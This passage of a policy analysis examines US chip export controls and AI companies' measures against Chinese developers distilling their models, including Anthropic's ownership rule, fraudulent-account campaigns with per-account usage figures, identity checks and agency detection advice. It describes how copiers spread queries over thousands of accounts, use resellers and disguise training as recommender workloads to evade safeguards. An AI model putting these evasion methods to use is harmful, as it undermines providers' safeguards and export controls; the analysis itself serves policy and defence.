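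Companies could also use the exemption for recommender systems to hide language model training. China's largest internet companies run online shops or video services and also train language models, often on the same kinds of chip. One of them could rent 20,000 chips, ostensibly to recommend products, and use half of them to train a new model. The operator would have to tell the two jobs apart by their electricity use and network traffic, which is harder when the customer has a reason to disguise one of them.

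The rule does not cover chips that are already in China, whether they were imported legally or smuggled. Nor does it cover chips made without any American technology. Few advanced chips fit that description, because US rules also apply to many foreign-made chips whose makers used American software or equipment. But if a Malaysian data centre installed purely Chinese chips, BIS could not require a licence for them, however many it rented to Chinese customers. Tighter limits on renting Nvidia's chips give Chinese developers another reason to pay for Chinese ones, and Zhipu has already trained an image generator on Huawei's chips.

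## Account checks at AI companies and the copying of models

A developer that cannot rent enough chips can make up part of the shortfall by training on answers from a rival's model. The rival has a strong reason to prevent this, and some AI companies now check who their customers are and who owns them. But an AI company has far more customers than a chip seller does, and most of them pay very little.

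### What distillation saves

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes this everyday meaning from an older technical one, which is training the weaker model to match the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every possible next word. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

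A developer that copies another company's model saves mostly on trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce many failed solutions to a programming problem before it finds a good one. The copying developer can collect good solutions from a model that has already been trained this way and skip many of the experiments that went into developing it.

A lab that distills another company's model still needs chips for the rest of the training. OpenThoughts 3, a public distillation dataset, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 8,000 tokens per prompt. At that length, 16 million answers would contain about 130 billion tokens. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many. But distillation makes computing thresholds less reliable, because a distilled model can be more capable than its training compute suggests.

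### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but some Chinese companies got access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced terms that bar any company whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the company operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies under Chinese control to share data or help intelligence services, and that these companies could use its models to train their own through distillation.

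Under this rule, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore could not have an Anthropic account, although at the time it could probably lawfully rent tens of thousands of chips from Megaspeed. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes the rule as the first public move of its kind by a major US AI firm and puts the possible revenue loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

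The rule works best on companies that use their own names. Anthropic can ask a business customer about its shareholders before signing a large contract, but investigating the owners of every $20-a-month account would make little sense.

### 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Of the more than 16 million exchanges (each a question and its answer) made through these accounts, Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers that open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen or disposable payment methods.

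The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not be unusual for a programmer. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts, many of which repeatedly sent nearly the same request about the same few skills. DeepSeek's accounts were also active at coordinated times and shared payment methods.

Anthropic then used network addresses and technical data attached to the requests to work out who was behind them. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own systems. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

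Anthropic mentions payment data for only one of the three campaigns, DeepSeek's. A bank would have had even less evidence, because a card payment for a software subscription is far below the $5,000 at which US banks generally have to report suspicious transactions.

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Fortune (2026) asked where improper copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic competes with all three companies and campaigns for export controls, so it stands to benefit from the accusations. Outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. US security agencies later accused the same three companies, but they may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and other AI companies.

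### Larger campaigns after February

The copying continued after the publicity. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and described campaigns by six other Chinese companies, including Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

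Dividing the exchanges by the number of accounts and days gives a rough idea of how visible each account was:

| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, passing on its own customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
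| Alibaba, April to June | More than 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | About 26 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 850 |

A limit on daily use might have caught Zhipu's accounts and Alibaba's busiest ones, but it would also have caught businesses that use Claude in their own software. The accounts in the first three rows were less active than those of many ordinary programmers. The figures are averages, so some accounts may have been much busier than others.

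### Checking identities

Anthropic asks some customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those that fail. This limits the burden on honest customers. Those it flags by mistake have to show identity papers, which is annoying but much better than being banned. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which resellers had exploited most.

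OpenAI instead tied its check to particular models. In April 2025 it announced that developers might have to verify their organisation before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. The check required a government-issued identity document, which could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

Under a rule like OpenAI's, someone who wanted 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 identity documents. This raises the cost of opening many accounts, but perhaps not enough to deter copying. At $100 per identity, the accounts would cost $2.4 million, just over 1% of the $190 million rent for the example training run. A copier might also need far fewer accounts, because a verified account can send many more questions than the average account did in February.

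Uren doubts that stricter identity checks would achieve much, because the resellers also serve professors, students and programmers in China and have already adapted to existing checks. The resellers charge as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price, which they can afford partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers, who use them for distillation. A developer that buys such records does not need an account. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on records it had bought from data vendors.

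An ownership check might do more good when the customer is a reseller. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. There are far fewer resellers than users, so an AI company could investigate the large resellers thoroughly.

### What the US government has done

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The White House promised to share information, help develop good practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren was unimpressed because the White House had promised only to explore accountability measures, not to take them.

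In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, named six companies. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) advises AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to compare activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the warning signs include accounts with similar registration and payment details.

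The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, to make them less useful for training. This would hurt a wrongly suspected customer more than an identity check would, because a customer who isn't told that their answers are worse can't correct the mistake.

AI companies need to share information because a company that copies models can switch to another supplier's. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly began distilling Google and Meta models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Anthropic already shares technical clues with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, but this is not a shared list of abusive accounts, and no such list appears to be public. FinCEN can find links between customers of different banks because every US bank must send it reports, but AI companies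 have no equivalent duty.

Penalties have been harder to agree on. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation itself is not illegal, although using a stolen card is. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that as of October the US had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. Uren cites a report that the administration had a plan to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held it back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

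Being on the Entity List might not have stopped the copying. Zhipu had been listed for well over a year when, according to Anthropic, it made more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days.

The US also put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but had lifted the controls by June 30, 2026. Uren thinks they would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

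### How much the copying contributes

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. Their evidence is mainly the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies valued the answers but not how much their models improved. Some of the agencies' dates also cannot be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either of those models came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

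Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and similar skills with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between Chinese and American models distillation could close.

Better evidence comes from a delay at Zhipu after copying became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites people familiar with the companies' plans. Zhipu had meant to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because the American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027.

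According to the same report, Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that losing all its rented chips abroad would by itself stretch this to a year or more. The two companies' problems are not directly comparable and the sources are anonymous, but the accounts suggest that a company trying to catch up still depends heavily on its own computing power, even when it has access to the answers of a rival's model.

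In the same month, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If the claim is true, better engineering can replace some of what Zhipu would have gained from copying or from more chips.

Followers can also learn from models that anyone may download. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that such models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. A developer that runs the model on its own chips does not need an account with an American company, so no account check applies.

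According to Interconnected, a technology newsletter, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large internet companies with plenty of their own data. Alibaba is one of those large companies, yet Anthropic attributes the biggest copying campaign to it. Alibaba may not have needed to copy Claude and may have done so because it was cheap.

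### Small accounts and large leases

Someone copying a model can spread their questions over 24,000 accounts and combine the answers afterwards with almost no extra work, because the questions do not depend on one another. A training run is much harder to divide, even into the 43 leases that would keep the example run below the November threshold.

Checking all of an AI company's customers would also cost much more than checking very large chip contracts. At $39 per check, the official estimate for the 2024 cloud proposal, a company with a million customers would spend $39 million and still learn little about most of them. Spending $5,000 on each of 500 such contracts would cost $2.5 million.

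Unlike many chip sellers, AI companies want to find the culprits. A copier that pays for its questions with a stolen card brings in no revenue and helps a competitor. Even so, Anthropic often identified the copiers only after they had collected millions of answers.

Catching a developer halfway through copying a model also achieves less than stopping a training run halfway. A developer that has collected 8 million of the 16 million answers it wanted can still train on those 8 million. But one that loses its chips on day 45 of a 90-day run has an unfinished model and has to find another 32,500 chips before it can continue.
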